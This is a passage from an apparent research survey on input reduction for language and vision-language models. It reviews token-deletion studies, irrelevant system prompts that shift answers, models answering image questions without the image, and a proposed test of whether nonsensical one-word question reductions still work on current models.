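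A similarity of 0.89 is also hard to interpret without a comparison. *FrugalPrompt* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) used BERTScore to compare summaries with reference texts. Deleting half of the prompt's tokens lowered the score only from 0.872 to 0.868, while a measure of shared word pairs fell from 0.073 to 0.057. BERTScore can evidently be high even when two texts share little wording. Scoring the outputs of unrelated prompts against each other would show how much of the 0.89 reflects a preserved answer.

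Raiyan and colleagues delete tokens without rewriting anything, so their method is closer to input reduction. It differs in that a small BERT encoder scores the tokens, rather than the language model that answers the prompt, and the method ranks them only once. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3 70B with one of their two scoring methods.

| Tokens kept | Classification | Question answering | Mathematical reasoning |
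|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.3% | 87.4% | 91.9% |
| 80% | 94.8% | 86.2% | 66.9% |
| 60% | 94.3% | 83.8% | 36.2% |
| 50% | 93.8% | 81.6% | 23.1% |

Classification hardly suffers, while reasoning loses a quarter of its accuracy points after the first fifth of the tokens has gone. Raiyan and colleagues explain this with an upper bound on the harm from deleting a set D of q tokens:

harm ≤ C · (sum of the scores of the tokens in D) + γ · q(q − 1)/2.

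The constant C relates a token's score to the harm of deleting it alone, and γ limits how much more harm deleting two tokens together can do than deleting each separately. A good ranking keeps the first term small but can't reduce the second, which grows with the square of the number of deletions. In a film review, many words express the same opinion, so γ may be small, while in an arithmetic problem, a number and the word for the operation applied to it are useless without each other.

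Wang, Hu and Bing deleted tokens from a prompt's worked examples to improve the model's answers rather than preserve them, and left the question intact. On six classification tasks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 69.6% accuracy with one full example per class. An evolutionary search removed about half of the prompt and raised the average to 77.5%, although the remaining text looked like gibberish. Words that name the classes often survived, so some of the shortened prompts still contained the possible answers.

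Wang and colleagues also tried attribution methods that rank all the tokens in one forward and one backward pass, and found that they generally failed to guide the pruning. This is evidence against gradient searches that rank a long prompt's tokens only once, but weaker evidence against those that recompute the scores after each deletion. The pruning also targeted accuracy over a whole dataset, not one saved answer.

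Text that means nothing to people may still carry information for a model, as scattered pixels may. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) searched for strings that look like noise to people but can be translated back into the original sentence by models. Different models could also answer simple questions about a passage in this form.

### Stripped questions and irrelevant instructions

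The searches described so far choose deletions by their effect on a model or by a score. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) instead removes words by part of speech, using the same rule for every model. The mildest level drops words such as "the", "in", "and" and "can". The second keeps only nouns, verbs and numbers, the third keeps only nouns and numbers, and the strictest keeps only the first 15 nouns and numbers. The system prompt and chat formatting stay the same.

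The second rule would reduce "Who did the Broncos defeat in the AFC Championship game?" to "did Broncos defeat AFC Championship game". A person who had the paragraph could still answer that, whereas the 2018 search reduced the question to "Who the defeat the".

Adeyemi and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on five sets of questions. Accuracy fell as the rules became stricter, to single digits in the worst cases. The models also tended to write longer answers to the stripped questions. At the mildest level, GPT-5.4 received about 15 fewer tokens per question but wrote 18 more, which raised the cost by 15%.

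Current models therefore depend on the wording of a question. This is consistent with one-word reductions, because a fixed rule removes words whether or not a particular model needs them, while a search deletes only words that the model can lose without changing its answer. The falling accuracy is also an average over many questions. Models probably kept the same answers to some questions throughout, and input reduction would need to examine those questions.

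Irrelevant text can also influence a model. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, looked for system prompts that have nothing to do with the task. A language model wrote candidates about personas, rituals or styles, and a filter rejected any that contained words related to the subject. The search kept the candidates that gave the highest accuracy and had the language model vary them over three rounds.

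With the best of these irrelevant prompts for each benchmark, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 59.8% when asked to think step by step and 68.0% with prompts that a tool had optimized for the task. On the other three models, the irrelevant prompts did about as well as the best alternatives. Batorski and colleagues also report that such prompts can steer a model towards the first option, a wrong answer or an even number, although they contain no such instruction.

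The accuracy gains may come partly from an instruction in the irrelevant prompts to answer the user's question directly. The steering results are more relevant to input reduction. If a prompt about a ritual can make a model favour the first option, a leftover word can also keep an answer in place without being evidence for it. One way to check is to put the same leftover words before a different question and see whether they push the model towards the same option.

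### Withholding the image or the question

The simplest way to reduce a vision-language model's input is to remove the whole image. *BTS* (2026) describes measuring the effect on the answer's probability by deleting the image tokens from the prompt and running the same network on the same question and the same beginning of the answer. This takes one extra text-only forward pass per answer token. If the saved answer's probability stays above the threshold, no set of image patches can count as the reason for that answer, just as SIS returns no subset when the fully masked input already passes the threshold.

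In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images without supplying the images. On average, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models described the missing image without sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. When the prompt included instructions of the kind benchmarks often add, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%. Asadi and colleagues judged confidence from the wording of the answers, so these rates don't measure the probability the models assigned to their answers.

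They then removed the images from six standard benchmarks, and four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. This ratio includes lucky guesses, so it can make the models seem to use the images less than they do. On questions with four options, a model that scores 80% with the image and guesses at random without it would still score 25%, or 31% of its usual accuracy.

Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat both the leading models and the average radiologist, which shows how much the text of the questions can reveal about the answers.

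Other tests found a larger role for the image.

| Study | With the image | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| *HumanVQA* (2026) | 57% to 94% correct | 49% to 60% correct |
| *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) | – | 34 to 61 points lower |
| *Seeing without Looking* (2026), LLaVA | 94% correct | 50% correct |

The choice of questions probably explains much of the disagreement. Across Ahmed and colleagues' ten kinds of data, the image added between 1 and 77 percentage points of accuracy. A single figure for how much vision-language models rely on images therefore means little unless we know which dataset it came from.

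The LLaVA result also shows how a default answer can look like a robust one. The 300 test questions had yes-or-no answers, and without an image the model always answered "no". Blacking out part of each image, at settings of 0.5 and 0.75, lowered overall accuracy from 94% to 88% and 78% respectively. Almost all of these losses were on questions whose right answer was "yes". On questions whose right answer was "no", accuracy was 96% with the full image, 99% and 95% at the two blackout settings, and 100% with no image. Input reduction on a "no" answer could therefore remove the whole image without showing what the model had seen in it.

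A correct answer without the image can also be luck. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reran GPT-6 Astra on 522 visual tasks with the pictures and videos removed. When asked whether a seated musician could reach the director, the model correctly answered no, saying the director was too far away, but it had no way to know the distance. In another case, it correctly placed one boat behind another, then gave the opposite answer on the next two attempts. Repeating the run would expose some of these lucky answers, but not a default answer that the model gives every time.

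A model's accuracy and confidence also depend on what replaces the image. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) replaced pictures with written descriptions, and LLaVA's accuracy fell from 88.3% to 72.3% while the model became severely overconfident. Generating a new picture from the description partly restored both accuracy and calibration. The new picture could contain no more information about the original than the description did, so some of the overconfidence came from the change from image to text.

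Researchers can also withhold the question. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, includes a test in which the model sees only the image and the answer options. The paper cites earlier work in which language models chose the right option surprisingly often without the question. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that multiple-choice scores predicted performance without options well only if the models reasoned before seeing the options. When researchers reduce a multiple-choice prompt, the options therefore provide clues, much like the paragraph in SQuAD. Running the model on the options alone shows how far they determine its answer.

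### Whether the one-word reductions still occur

No published study appears to have reproduced the nonsensical one-word reductions of 2018 on language models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether current models would still answer "Colorado Springs experiments" with high confidence when the question is reduced to "did".

Several recent methods compute the gradients needed to delete words from a question until the answer changes, but use them for other purposes. *GrAInS* (2025) finds influential tokens in order to steer the behaviour of language and vision-language models. *Saliency-driven Dynamic Token Pruning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses gradients to train a component that drops tokens inside the network. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in masked positions over several rounds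 instead of generating text from left to right. It holds the generated text fixed and averages gradients between a masked prompt and the real one.

Related evidence gives reasons to expect either result. Models that describe missing images might also fill in a missing question. But chat models can ask what the user meant, which DrQA could not do, and their accuracy drops when a fixed rule strips the question.

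A direct test would take little compute. A complete leave-one-out search on an 11-word question takes 66 forward passes, so 200 SQuAD questions of that length would take 13,200, plus the runs in which the model answers freely. With an open-weight model, the test could also compare this search with the gradient search. The controls should include an empty question and questions shortened at random.

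The test would also need two versions of the instructions. The first would require the model to answer with words from the paragraph, as DrQA did. The second would also let it reply that the question is incomplete. If the model still gave its original answer to "did" only under the first version, it could recognize the fragment as inadequate but would answer when told to. If it gave that answer a high probability under both versions, the 2018 result would hold for that model too.
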